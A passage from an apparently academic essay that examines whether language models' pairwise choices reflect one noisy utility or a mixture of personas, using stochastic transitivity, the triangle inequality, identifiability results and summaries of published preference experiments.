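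The axis seems to come mostly from pre-training. Pushing models that had only been pre-trained towards the Assistant's end made them write more text from the point of view of therapists and consultants.

Lu and colleagues also ran simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the Assistant's end when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about the nature of AI. The content of the latest user message predicted much of the variation in the next reply's position ($R^2$ between 0.53 and 0.77). Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties models only loosely to the Assistant. None of the three models was a frontier model, and none reasoned in text before answering.

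This is good evidence that models represent many characters and that context moves them between characters, but it does not measure preferences. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, yet the demon role leads to more harmful answers, so two characters at the same distance can have very different utilities. Each role's position is also an average over many answers, so the Assistant's position could come from one consistent character or from many similar ones.

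### The mixture formula

The persona-mixture hypothesis can be written as

$$P(\text{choice} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_k P(k \mid \text{context})\; P(\text{choice} \mid k, \text{context}).$$

The first factor is the weight of persona k in the context, and the second is how often that persona would make the choice. *R²A* (2026), a paper on matching personas to tasks, uses the same formula with an integral in place of the sum. It calls the factors persona selection and persona realisation. It also notes that they need not correspond to separate parts of the model.

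Any choice probability can be written in this form, so the formula can't be wrong, and its fit isn't evidence for anything. If a model picks A over B half the time, there may be two personas with firm and opposite preferences, or one persona that answers at random. The hypothesis rules something out only if it adds restrictions, for example that there are few personas, that each has stable preferences, or that the weights don't depend on the options.

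When a model answers with one letter, a sampling temperature below 1 increases the share of the more likely answer, for example from 70% to about 84% at a temperature of 0.5. So if personas with firm preferences produce the answers, choice frequencies match the personas' weights only at a temperature of 1. Near zero, the model gives the majority's answer, and its choices no longer reveal a minority persona.

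### From personas to a unanimity relation

To apply the theorems here, we can assign each persona k a utility function $u_k$ and define U as the set of these functions for all personas with positive weight in the context. Lottery p then counts as at least as good as lottery q when every function in U gives p at least as high an expected utility. For a finite list of outcomes, this relation satisfies all the axioms of the theorem for lotteries, whatever the functions are.

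To link the personas to the model's behaviour, we must also assume that each persona always picks the option it ranks higher. The model then behaves like the agent that draws $u_1$ or $u_2$ at random for each choice, except that it draws a persona instead of a utility function.

The mathematics is easy, and all the difficulty is in the assumptions about personas.

### Whether each persona has a utility

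Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, come closest to measuring utilities for separate personas. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to carry out, from a pool of 6,000, and fitted a score to each task. They also fitted scores under prompts that assigned other personas, including an evil one. The evil persona's scores had a correlation of −0.146 with the default Assistant's. Exactly opposite scores would have a correlation of −1, so the two sets are closer to unrelated than to opposite.

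Gilg and colleagues trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, to predict the Assistant's task scores. On tasks the probe had not seen, its predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the measured scores for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. The Assistant's preferences among tasks are therefore fairly systematic. This predictability is better evidence of consistency than the scores alone, since the fitting procedure returns scores for inconsistent choices too. But each task is a sure outcome, and the experiment can't test independence without lotteries.

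A persona's preferences also change with the prompt. Adding a line such as "you adore cheese" shifted the models' choices in the expected direction, and the probe's predictions closely tracked the shift. One could call the cheese lover a new persona, but then the set of utilities can grow without limit. One could instead say that the old persona's utility depends on context, but then the set has to be measured again for every prompt.

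Some personas probably also don't maximise expected utility at all. *Simulators* points out that the people in training text are often irrational, habitual and fickle, and a faithful simulation of them would be too. If a persona has incomplete preferences that fit the theorem of Dubra and colleagues, we can replace its single utility function with its own set of functions, and the construction still works. But a persona that judges lotteries by their worst case violates independence, and then the shared ranking of lotteries may have no expected multi-utility representation. For sure outcomes, each persona's ranking only needs to be a preorder, because the comparisons shared by several preorders also form a preorder. This weaker version of the claim is nearly trivial, since every preorder over sure outcomes has a multi-utility representation.

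### When the question changes who answers

The weights in the mixture formula depend on the context, and the context includes the options. A question that mentions a job near family may make a family-minded character more likely. Suppose a model has two personas, with utilities $u_1$ and $u_2$, and the personas' weights vary with the question as follows.

| Question | Weight on the persona with $u_1$ | Answer in 90% of trials |
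|---|---|---|
| A or Q | 90% | A |
| Q or B | 90% | Q |
| A or B | 10% | B |

The model picks A over Q, Q over B and B over A, each in 90% of trials, although both personas have transitive preferences. This can't happen with fixed weights, because the persona with $u_1$ picks A over Q, Q over B and A over B, so the model would make each of those three choices with a frequency equal to that persona's weight. A cycle in which every choice is made in 90% of trials needs at least ten options if the weights are fixed, but only three if they shift.

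If the weights can shift freely, the persona hypothesis is compatible with almost any pattern of choices, so we can't test it by checking whether choices are transitive or form cycles.

We don't know how far the weights shift in practice. The Assistant Axis results show that the latest message strongly affects which character answers, but they compare messages as different as a request for a checklist and an account of emotional distress. Replacing A with A+ in an otherwise identical question is a much smaller change, so I expect a much smaller shift, though these results don't measure it.

 

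### One contrarian is enough

Unanimity also depends on where the set ends. Suppose a model assigns a weight of 0.001 to a contrarian whose utility is $-u_1$. If $u_1$ and $-u_1$ are both in U, then p is at least as good as q only if

$$E_p(u_1) \ge E_q(u_1) \quad\text{and}\quad -E_p(u_1) \ge -E_q(u_1),$$

which means that the two lotteries tie on $u_1$. The agent no longer prefers A+ to A, and all four outcomes in the running example become incomparable. If every persona in the set has an opposite, no strict preferences survive among any options.

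Characters with opposing preferences are easy to find. One of the personas that Gilg and colleagues prompted is a contrarian, and *Simulators* treats the ability to simulate opposite goals as a basic feature of a predictive model. Under the Bayesian sketch of post-training, a persona that starts with nonzero weight keeps nonzero weight if it had any chance of giving the trained answers. The unanimity relation is therefore nearly empty if the set literally includes every persona the model can simulate.

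An experimenter would probably never notice the contrarian. If its weight is 0.001, it has a 9.5% chance of answering at least once in 100 independent trials, and it takes about 3,000 trials to raise that chance to 95%. Even then, one odd answer could just as well be an error.

The obvious remedy is to leave out personas with very little weight. Shanahan and colleagues say that only a tiny subset of characters has a probability significantly above zero at any time, which supports using a cut-off but doesn't determine where to set it. The result also depends on how we count characters. Twelve slightly different contrarians with a weight of 0.9% each all fall below a cut-off of 1%, although together they give nearly 11% of the answers. If we count them as one persona, they stay in the set and break unanimity.

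Near-unanimity avoids this problem because it depends only on the total weight behind each comparison, but it may not be transitive. An analyst can keep transitivity by dropping whole personas, or avoid counting personas by setting a threshold on answers. The model does not determine which to choose.

### What post-training leaves behind

These experiments show that a model can express many rankings when prompted to adopt different personas, but not that any of those rankings affects the model's choices when the prompt assigns no persona.

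Gilg and colleagues found that personas share some of the mechanisms behind their choices. A probe trained on the Assistant predicted the evil persona's scores with a correlation of 0.243, even though the Assistant's own scores correlate negatively with them. The researchers also added the probe's direction to the model's activations on one task and subtracted it on the other. Changing the steering from strongly against a task to strongly in favor of it raised the chance of choosing that task from about 5% to about 95%, on average over six personas. The personas seem to share a representation of "good" that they apply to different things, rather than each having a separate store of utilities. The researchers found no clear sign of a single underlying agent whose preferences all the personas share.

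Post-training might still leave a single persona that is undecided. An Assistant modelled on a careful adviser could regard neither job as better and answer at random only because the prompt requires a letter. Its answers would split evenly between A and B, and between A+ and B, as would those of two equally weighted personas with firm, opposite preferences. Asking each question in a fresh context can't distinguish these cases, but asking several in one context might.

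### A mixture is not a ranking

Even if every assumption holds, a persona mixture differs from a multi-utility representation. The mixture has weights and produces choice frequencies, while the representation is an unweighted set of utilities that ranks options but may leave some pairs unranked. The table compares three mixtures in which each persona always follows its own utility.

| Mixture | A over B | A+ over A | Coin toss for A or B over Q |
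|---|---|---|---|
| Half $u_1$, half $u_2$ | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 99% $u_1$, 1% $u_2$ | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Half and half, with Q raised to 0.55 on $u_1$ | 50% | 100% | 50% |

The mixtures in the top two rows have the same unanimity relation, although one model looks undecided between A and B and the other looks almost certain. In the bottom row, Q is still between A and B on $u_1$, so every frequency among the four outcomes is the same as in the top row. But the coin toss's score on $u_1$, 0.40, is now lower than Q's, so the characters no longer all prefer the toss to Q. Choices among sure outcomes can therefore reveal the weights without revealing the ranking of lotteries.

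A mixture determines a unanimity relation, but different mixtures can produce the same one. The relation also doesn't guide what the model does, because a model that has to answer with a letter samples one whether or not its personas agree. For a mixture, then, "incomplete preferences" is an observer's summary of where the personas agree, much as a pollster might list the questions that all voters answered the same way.

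### Other ways to read the same answers

The simplest rival view is that there is one Assistant with one utility, and any other variation in its choices is noise. In its favor, developers aim post-training at a single character, the Assistant's scores in Gilg and colleagues' experiment carry over to new tasks, and the coin-flip result suggests that the Assistant's preferences affect more than its own dialogue. An even split that persists after one option improves by more than noise could hide would count against this view, although sensitivity to wording might still explain the split.

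A single Assistant character with incomplete preferences is a better explanation of that pattern. People often decline to rank careers or ways of life, and a character built from their writing might do the same. The utilities that represent its preferences need not belong to any character.

The many-persona view claims more specifically that the gaps in a model's preferences come from characters who each have a ranking. It explains why the manner and values of a model's answers can change together during a conversation, which independent noise would not explain. But most of the evidence for it comes from changes of context, whereas a mixture requires several characters to be active in the same context.

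Alternatively, the model may have no preferences at all. Shanahan and colleagues hold that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, and that only its characters can appear to have them. On this view, a unanimity relation over the characters may be well defined, but calling it the model's preference is a mistake.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, discuss which entity, if any, would have the mental states. They report that the philosopher David Chalmers rejects the model as a whole, partly because its behaviour varies too much between contexts for any coherent description. They think the model as it runs in a single conversation is a stronger candidate, and they add two candidates based on personas. The choice of entity affects how to interpret an even split between A and B. If each conversation is a separate subject, an even split across 100 fresh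 contexts is a disagreement among 100 subjects, each of which may have complete preferences. If the Assistant is one subject across conversations, the same split could be a gap in its preferences.

A model that simulates many characters doesn't necessarily have a set of utilities. Simulation makes many rankings available, but a meaningful multi-utility representation also requires several personas with substantial weight in one fixed context, preferences that stay the same from question to question, and a principled rule for which utilities to include. For lotteries, each persona's preferences must also satisfy independence. There is good evidence that models can take on characters with different preferences, but much weaker evidence that such characters compete when a model gives an ordinary answer. This competition is most likely in choices on which post-training gave no guidance.

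## One noisy utility or several

A model that chooses A over B in half of its trials may have one utility and a lot of noise, or several personas that disagree. Both explanations fit any single choice frequency, so a test has to use the pattern of frequencies across several pairs. The patterns that count against a single utility depend heavily on the kind of noise we allow.

### Scores plus noise

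In a single-utility noise model, every option i has a fixed score $\theta_i$. On each trial a random error shifts the score of each option on offer, and the agent picks the higher total:

$$p_{ij} = P(\theta_i + \varepsilon_i > \theta_j + \varepsilon_j).$$

The Bradley–Terry model assumes independent errors with a Gumbel distribution, the same errors that Buchanan and Foster derive from softmax sampling. The difference between two such errors has a logistic distribution, so

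$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}.$$

Suppose an agent has the single utility v from the running example, and its Bradley–Terry scores are ten times v: 5.5 for A+, 5.0 for B, 4.5 for A and 3.5 for Q. The agent chooses A+ over B in 62% of trials, B over A in 62%, and A+ over A in 73%. The first two rates determine the third because the gaps between scores add up (0.5 + 0.5 = 1). Adding the same number to every score changes none of the rates, so, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) points out, choice data can't determine the scores until the analyst imposes a constraint, such as a fixed sum.

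The other standard model, which the psychologist L. L. Thurstone introduced in 1927, has normally distributed errors. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fit a version of it to the choices of language models. Each option i has its own mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, and the errors are independent. If $\Phi(t)$ stands for the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t, the choice rate is

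$$p_{ij} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right).$$

If all the variances are equal, the choice rate depends only on the gap between the means, as in Bradley–Terry. If the variances differ, the same gap can produce a rate near 100% for one pair and near 50% for another.

### Strong stochastic transitivity

Transitivity is a property of rankings, and there are several ways to extend it to frequencies. Suppose an agent chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that it choose x over z at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires

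$$p_{xz} \ge \max(p_{xy},\, p_{yz}).$$

One utility with independent, identically distributed errors always satisfies the strong condition. If the errors come from one continuous distribution, the difference $\varepsilon_j-\varepsilon_i$ has the same distribution for every pair, symmetric around zero, so $p_{ij} = F(\theta_i-\theta_j)$, where $F$ never decreases and $F(0)=\tfrac12$. For any positive gap $d$, $F(d)$ is above one half, because two draws from the same distribution always have some chance of landing within $d$ of each other. So if $p_{xy}$ and $p_{yz}$ are both at least one half, then $\theta_x \ge \theta_y \ge \theta_z$. The gap between $x$ and $z$ is the sum of the other two gaps, which are both nonnegative, so it is at least as large as either. Since $F$ never decreases, $p_{xz}$ is at least as large as both $p_{xy}$ and $p_{yz}$. The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the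 error distribution, so it covers Bradley–Terry, Thurstone's model with equal variances, and every other model of this kind.

*Boundedly rational expected utility theory* restates an equivalent condition found by Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo: if x does at least as well as y against one rival, it must do so against every rival.

A mixture of $u_1$ and $u_2$ breaks this rule without any cycle. If 60% of the weight is on $u_1$, the model chooses A+ over A in every trial, A over B in 60% of trials, and A+ over B in 60%. Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to choose A+ over B in every trial. Sweetening therefore tests the strong condition. Under one utility with identical errors, if A+ beats A every time, it must also beat any option no better than A every time.

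People also fail the test. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* cites a review that reports plentiful evidence that people violate strong stochastic transitivity, but only thin evidence that they violate the weak form. A single persona that faithfully imitated one person might therefore fail the test too.

### Errors of unequal size

A violation of the strong condition does not establish that there are several utilities, because the proof holds only when the errors are identically distributed. A single noisy utility can violate the condition if, for example, three options have means 1, 0 and −0.1 and normal errors with standard deviations 0.1, 0.1 and 5.

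| Comparison | Gap between means | Standard deviation of the difference | Choice rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First over second | 1.0 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Second over third | 0.1 | 5.00 | 0.51 |
| First over third | 1.1 | 5.00 | 0.59 |

The last row violates strong stochastic transitivity, which requires a rate of about 1.00 there, even though the agent has a single ordering of the options. Weak stochastic transitivity still holds, as it must in any Thurstone model with independent errors, because $\Phi$ is above one half exactly when the gap between the means is positive. The majority choices therefore always follow the order of the means.

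These numbers closely resemble the result of a sweetening test, with the first option as A+, the second as A and the third as B. If an agent has very little idea how good B is, a modest improvement to A barely changes how often it chooses A over B. An even split that persists after sweetening is therefore strong evidence against one utility with identical errors, but it is compatible with one utility and one badly judged option.

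Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, write that all random utility models, including Thurstone's, satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This is true only if the errors are identically distributed. Their test, which finds violations in nearly every case, therefore rules out a single utility with identically distributed errors, but not the model that Mazeika and colleagues fit, in which each option has its own variance.

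Errors can also break the strong condition if similar options share them. A and A+ have nearly the same description, so an agent that overrates A on one trial would probably overrate A+ on that trial too. Suppose A and B both score 0.467 and A+ scores 0.567, as they do for the agent that weights $u_1$ at 5/9. Every error has a standard deviation of about 1, but the errors for A and A+ are the same except for a small independent part with a standard deviation of 0.03. The shared part cancels when the agent compares A+ with A, so it chooses A+ in 99% of trials. The shared part remains when the agent compares either option with B, and it chooses A over B in 50% of trials and A+ over B in 53%.

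I find this explanation more natural than the idea that B is badly judged, because it needs no special assumption about either option. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, reviews models with dependent comparisons and considers them more realistic than the usual ones, though numerically harder to fit.

### Three personas and a cycle

Cycles look like better evidence of disagreement. Consider the three rankings of x, y and z from the near-unanimity example, but with equal weights on the three personas.

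| Persona | Ranking, best first | x over y? | y over z? | z over x? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | x, y, z | yes | yes | no |
| Second | y, z, x | no | yes | yes |
| Third | z, x, y | yes | no | yes |

Suppose a model has three equally likely personas, which rank the options x > y > z, y > z > x, and z > x > y. If the model draws one persona for each answer, it chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x, each in two thirds of trials. Every persona is transitive, but the majority choices form a cycle and violate even weak stochastic transitivity. Chawla and colleagues trace this observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century work on church elections. Condorcet later formalised it as the voting paradox.

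Independent normal errors can't produce a cycle, because the majority choices follow the means. Errors of other shapes can, and *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities* (Vuksanovic and Hildebrand, 2020) illustrates this with three-sided dice. One die has the faces 1, 5 and 9, another has 2, 6 and 7, and the last has 3, 4 and 8. The second beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third, each with probability 5/9. All three dice have an average of 5, but changing the 9 to 9.6 and the 7 to 7.3 gives them a strict order of averages without altering any comparison. An agent with a single ordering by average score can therefore make cyclic choices if the errors on different options have different shapes.

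If the scores are independent and never tie, the lowest of the three rates in such a cycle can't exceed $(\sqrt5-1)/2$, or about 0.618, whatever the scores' distributions. If x, y and z now stand for the three rates and x is the smallest, a cycle is possible only when $x+yz \le 1$. For rates of 2/3 the left side is 10/9, so no single ordering with independent noise can produce the personas' cycle.

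Longer cycles separate the two explanations better. With n personas and n options in place of the ten in the earlier circular example, every link in the cycle has a rate of $(n-1)/n$. For independent errors, Vuksanovic and Hildebrand give the highest rate that every link can reach as

$$\pi_n = 1-\frac{1}{4\cos^2(\pi/(n+2))},$$

which approaches 3/4 as the number of options grows.

| Options in the cycle | Limit with independent errors | Limit with personas of fixed weight |
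|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.618 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| 10 | 0.732 | 0.900 |

For three options, the gap between the limits is about five percentage points, which is roughly the standard error of one choice frequency after 100 trials. An experimenter would need many more than 100 trials to show that a three-option cycle is too strong for independent noise to produce.

The absence of cycles is only weak evidence against a mixture of personas. Two personas with firm rankings and unequal weights never produce a cycle, because the heavier one prevails in every disagreement. The mixture of $u_1$ and $u_2$ therefore passes any test for cycles, even though they order four of the six pairs differently.

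### The triangle inequality

Mixtures of orderings have a limit of their own. In any strict ranking of x, y and z, consider the three claims that x is above y, that y is above z, and that z is above x. They can't all be true, and they can't all be false, so either one or two of them are true. Averaging over personas with fixed weights gives

$$1 \le P(x,y)+P(y,z)+P(z,x) \le 2,$$

where $P(x,y)$ is the rate at which the model chooses x over y. *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation* states the condition in this form. Since $P(z,x) = 1-P(x,z)$, the upper limit is the same as

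$$P(x,y)+P(y,z)-P(x,z) \le 1,$$

which researchers call the triangle inequality. It is also the source of the earlier guarantee that two comparisons with support t imply support of at least 2t − 1 for the third.

The probabilities in the three personas' cycle add up to exactly 2, the most that a mixture with fixed weights can reach with three options. A cycle of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 adds up to 2.7, so fixed weights cannot produce it. The earlier model with such a cycle had only two personas, but their weights changed with the question.

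The inequality rules out most cycles. If we picked three rates at random between one half and one and arranged them in a cycle, a mixture could produce about 17% of the resulting cycles, and independent errors could produce about 9%.

For up to five options, the condition is sufficient as well as necessary, so if every triple satisfies it, some mixture of orderings reproduces all the choice rates. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applies this test to people, who made up to 15 choices on each of the ten pairs from a set of five items. Preferences can be unstable but transitive because a person's answers can vary a good deal while every answer comes from some transitive ranking.

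With six options, the triangle inequalities no longer guarantee that a mixture of personas can produce a model's choice rates. In Candeal's example of six jobs, suppose a model always prefers a job with two perks to a job with just one of those perks, and splits evenly on everything else. All the triangle inequalities hold. Each persona must also rank two perks above either one alone, and we already know that such a ranking can't put good pay above the other two perks together and also put a short commute above the other two together. The same holds for any two of the perks, so each persona can rank at most one perk above the other two together. The rates at which the model makes these three choices can therefore add up to at most 1, but here they add up to 1.5.

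Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) note in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* that neither weak stochastic transitivity nor the mixture condition implies the other. The three personas' cycle satisfies the mixture condition but violates weak transitivity. Rates of 0.9 for x over y, 0.9 for y over z and 0.5 for x over z satisfy weak transitivity but violate the mixture condition, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.5 is 1.3, which is above the limit of 1. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on the brain-imaging study *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, treat the two conditions as different ways of modelling variable choice. They used both to reclassify the participants, and argued that the study's numerical index of intransitivity had no basis in a model of choice. A simple count of cycles in a language model's answers is open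 to the same criticism.

For one-token answers in a fixed presentation order, changing the temperature moves every rate towards or away from one half but never across it, and never changes which of two rates is higher. If we know the rates exactly, temperature therefore doesn't change whether either form of stochastic transitivity holds, but it can change whether the triangle inequality holds. A cycle with rates of 2/3 at a temperature of 1 satisfies the inequality, but at 0.5 its rates are 0.8, which no mixture can produce. A cycle with rates of 0.9 at a temperature of 1 violates the inequality until the temperature is raised above about 3.2. Song and colleagues point out that pushing all choices towards 50–50 satisfies the mixture condition trivially, without making the preferences more coherent.

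### Two meanings of "random utility model"

Single-utility noise models also satisfy the triangle inequality, so the inequality can't distinguish noise from personas, and a violation counts against both explanations. We can treat the agent in a noise model as drawing an error for every option, including those not on offer, and ranking the options by utility plus error. Each draw gives a complete ranking, so the noise model is itself a mixture of rankings with fixed weights.

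This is easy to miss because the term "random utility model" has two uses. *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation* distinguishes an ordinal sense from a cardinal or parametric one. In the ordinal sense, the agent draws any utility function at random and maximises it, so the three personas are a random utility model. Chawla and colleagues use a narrower sense, a fixed score for each option plus independent, identically distributed noise, and contrast random utility models with mixtures. Buchanan and Foster also use the narrow sense when they prove that softmax sampling within a single prompt is a random utility model. Random utility models can't produce cycles in the narrow sense, but they can in the ordinal sense, which covers both explanations.

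| Explanation | Strong stochastic transitivity | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One utility, independent and identically distributed errors | holds | holds | holds |
| One utility, independent normal errors of different sizes | can fail | holds | holds |
| One utility, independent errors of different shapes | can fail | can fail | holds |
| Personas with fixed weights | can fail | can fail | holds |
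| Personas whose weights change with the question | can fail | can fail | can fail |

The overlap is larger if we allow correlated errors. For example, x, y and z could have the same fixed score, with errors of (1, 0, −1), (−1, 1, 0) or (0, −1, 1), each with probability one third. The resulting rankings are x, y, z in the first case, y, z, x in the second, and z, x, y in the third. These are the rankings of the three personas, now described as one indifferent agent with noise. The errors are identically distributed, since each is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, but they aren't independent, since any two have a correlation of −1/2.

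Any mixture of orderings can be rewritten as one utility with correlated noise. Chawla and colleagues therefore list as a limitation that their method can't separate correlated noise from several orderings unless it models the correlations explicitly. We can at best use choice frequencies to determine whether the noise is independent across options, which doesn't settle whether a model has one noisy utility or several. Attributing the correlations to "personas" requires further evidence that the same rankings recur and that each belongs to a recognisable character.

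### What pair frequencies leave open

A 50–50 split on a single pair fits indifference, noise, position bias and disagreement between personas equally well.

Position bias is the easiest to detect, if the experimenter keeps the two presentation orders apart. A model that always picks the first option chooses x in 100% of trials in one order and 0% in the other. Mazeika and colleagues pool the two orders to obtain one distribution for each pair. Pooling stops the bias from favouring either option, but the bias still pulls every rate towards one half. Chawla and colleagues include a term for random answers in their model:

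$$p_{ij} = \frac{\alpha}{2} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}.$$

With probability $\alpha$ the model tosses a fair coin, and otherwise it follows its scores. The coin-toss term is included because language models sometimes refuse to choose and may say that they are picking at random. But a model that picks the first option with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise follows its scores, gives the same choice rates once we pool the two orders in which the options are presented. A high estimate of $\alpha$ in pooled data could therefore come from random answers or from position bias.

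Measuring every pair doesn't necessarily identify the personas either. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove this for a population of users who each make one choice between two options. Half of the users have some set of tastes, the other half have exactly the opposite tastes, and all of them choose with Bradley–Terry noise. If the two options' scores differ by d for the first half, they differ by −d for the second, and the overall choice rate is

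$$\frac12\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}+\frac12\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{d}}=\frac12.$$

The result is 50% on every pair, whatever the tastes are. A population with no preferences would produce the same result, so more data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two. Fresh-context trials with a language model have the same structure, since each answer may come from a newly drawn persona.

Choices among three options do distinguish these populations. If x, y and z score 2, 0 and −2 for half of the users and −2, 0 and 2 for the other half, the population as a whole chooses x in 44% of trials, y in 12% and z in 44%. Indifferent users would choose each option a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues take from econometrics a theorem that one choice per user from three or more options is enough to determine the whole distribution of tastes. The theorem applies when users' scores are a weighted sum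 of known features, the features vary enough around zero, tastes are independent of which options each user sees, and extreme tastes are not too common.

Another experiment used simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Models from a clustering method that used two-way choices predicted the opposed personalities' choices with 52% and 55% accuracy. With three-way choices, accuracy rose to 58% for both, compared with 76% and 77% for models trained with the true labels. Accuracy on the third personality fell from 65% to 63%. The gain for the opposed personalities was small, so identification in theory doesn't guarantee good recovery from a limited sample.

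For personas without noise, three options are simple enough to work out by hand. The weight of the ranking z, x, y is

$$w(z,x,y) = P(x,y) - P(x \text{ from all three}),$$

because the persona with this ranking is the only one that picks x over y but drops x when z is available. In the three-persona cycle, this gives 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, as it should. The same subtraction gives the weights of the other five rankings, and a negative answer would show that no fixed mixture fits. Pair rates alone aren't enough, since three of them can't determine six weights that sum to one. With five options there are 120 possible rankings and only ten pair rates.

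Stronger assumptions can make up for some of the missing data. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that pair rates determine a mixture of exactly two Bradley–Terry components, except in a set of special cases with measure zero. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* states that this requires at least five options, with every pair compared. Counting unknowns makes that number plausible. Two components on $n$ options have $2(n-1)$ free scores and one free weight. Four options therefore give seven unknowns and only six pair rates, while five options give nine unknowns and ten pair rates.

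The result about opposite tastes is one of the special cases, so this result doesn't contradict it. But "binary choices can't identify a mixture" is too strong as a general statement, because they can if we assume that there are two personas and that each has logistic noise. Nobody knows how many personas a language model has, and an analyst who assumes the wrong noise may get two components from an agent with one utility. When Chawla and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, it recovered up to four components well and did worse with five. The simulated data came from the same statistical model as the method, so the test shows that the fitting works but not whether language models satisfy the assumptions.

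Complete rankings contain far more information than pairwise comparisons. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by choosing the best option, then the best of the rest, and so on. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* reports that the exact frequencies of complete rankings of ten options determine almost every mixture of up to 24 Plackett–Luce components.

Several binary choices can also be enough if we know they came from the same user. Chidambaram and colleagues show that sufficiently varied comparisons determine one user's tastes, though the number of comparisons must grow with the number of features. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is a series of questions in one context, which helps only if the same persona answers all of them.

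### Other sources of cycles

A single character can also produce a cycle by using a simple rule to compare options that differ in more than one respect. Song and colleagues use sets of gambles that Tversky designed to reveal one such rule. In one set, the chance of winning rises in small steps while the prize falls.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7/24 | \$5.00 |
| 2 | 8/24 | \$4.75 |
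| 3 | 9/24 | \$4.50 |
| 4 | 10/24 | \$4.25 |
| 5 | 11/24 | \$4.00 |

Under this rule, a lexicographic semiorder, a character compares the chances of winning first and considers the prizes only if the chances are too close to matter. Suppose the character ignores a difference of 1/24 but not one of 2/24. It chooses gamble 1 over gamble 2 and gamble 2 over gamble 3, both for the larger prize, but gamble 3 over gamble 1 for the better chance. It makes these choices in every trial, so their three rates add up to 3, which violates the triangle inequality. If the character also answers at random much of the time, each rate may fall below 2/3, and an analyst could then mistake the cycle for a mixture of three personas.

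Counting advantages has a similar effect. Suppose three flats x, y and z rank in that order on rent, in the order y, z, x on size, and in the order z, x, y on location. A character that picks the flat that ranks higher on more of the three criteria always chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. The three rankings are the same as the personas' rankings, but here all three contribute to each answer.

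Chawla and colleagues describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts" whose weighted aggregate produces each answer, but their statistical model draws one component for each comparison. If personas voted before every answer, any cycles would have choice rates near 100%. Drawing one persona at a time with fixed weights can't push all three rates in a three-option cycle above 2/3. A cycle with all three rates well above that limit is therefore evidence against such draws, and suggests a vote, a rule like Tversky's, or weights that change with the question.

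## What experiments on language models have found

Most experiments on language models' preferences present pairs of options and test whether one ranking can explain the answers. In large models, one ranking explains most of them. The case for several rankings rests on the remaining answers, which have more than one possible cause.

### One utility for 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues make the broadest case for a single utility. They collected 500 short descriptions of events, from receiving a kayak to a devastating asteroid impact, and asked models which of two events they would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B". In most experiments they gave a model each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, with the options in both orders. To avoid asking about all 124,750 pairs, they started with a random round, then concentrated on pairs with similar fitted scores and on events that had appeared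 in few comparisons.

They fitted Thurstone's model with a separate variance for each outcome, so a test that assumes equal noise can't refute their single-utility account.

The account fit larger models better. Their fitted utilities predicted choices on held-out pairs more accurately, and their preferences contained fewer cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if coin tosses settled every comparison. Mazeika and colleagues also offered lotteries, such as a 50% chance of \$100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They compared the utility fitted to each lottery from the model's choices with the average utility of its prizes, and the two were closer in larger models. This was also true when the model had to judge the probabilities itself, as with an election.

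Large models clearly don't answer these questions arbitrarily, but a mixture of personas could pass the same tests. The accuracy figures depend only on which option a model chooses more often. When two personas have unequal weights, the heavier one's utility predicts every majority choice, and no cycles appear. A mixture could also pass the lottery test. If each persona has an expected utility, the average of their utilities is also an expected utility, and a fit close to that average will pass.

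The choice of outcomes also favors the single-utility account. Nearly everyone would prefer a kayak to an asteroid impact, so many triples have an obvious order. Even with an overall cycle rate below 1%, the rate could be much higher among outcomes of similar value, where personas would be most likely to disagree.

Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as one sign of completeness. They found that larger models favoured one option more strongly, and more consistently across framings. This leaves fewer pairs that the models might not rank. But a model that must answer with a letter might use a fixed rule to choose between options it doesn't rank, and those choices would look like preferences.

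### When the answer depends on position

One such rule is to pick whatever comes first. Mazeika and colleagues looked at pairs of options on which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no clear preference once answers from both orders were pooled. Within each order, the models often chose consistently. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" whichever option came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B".

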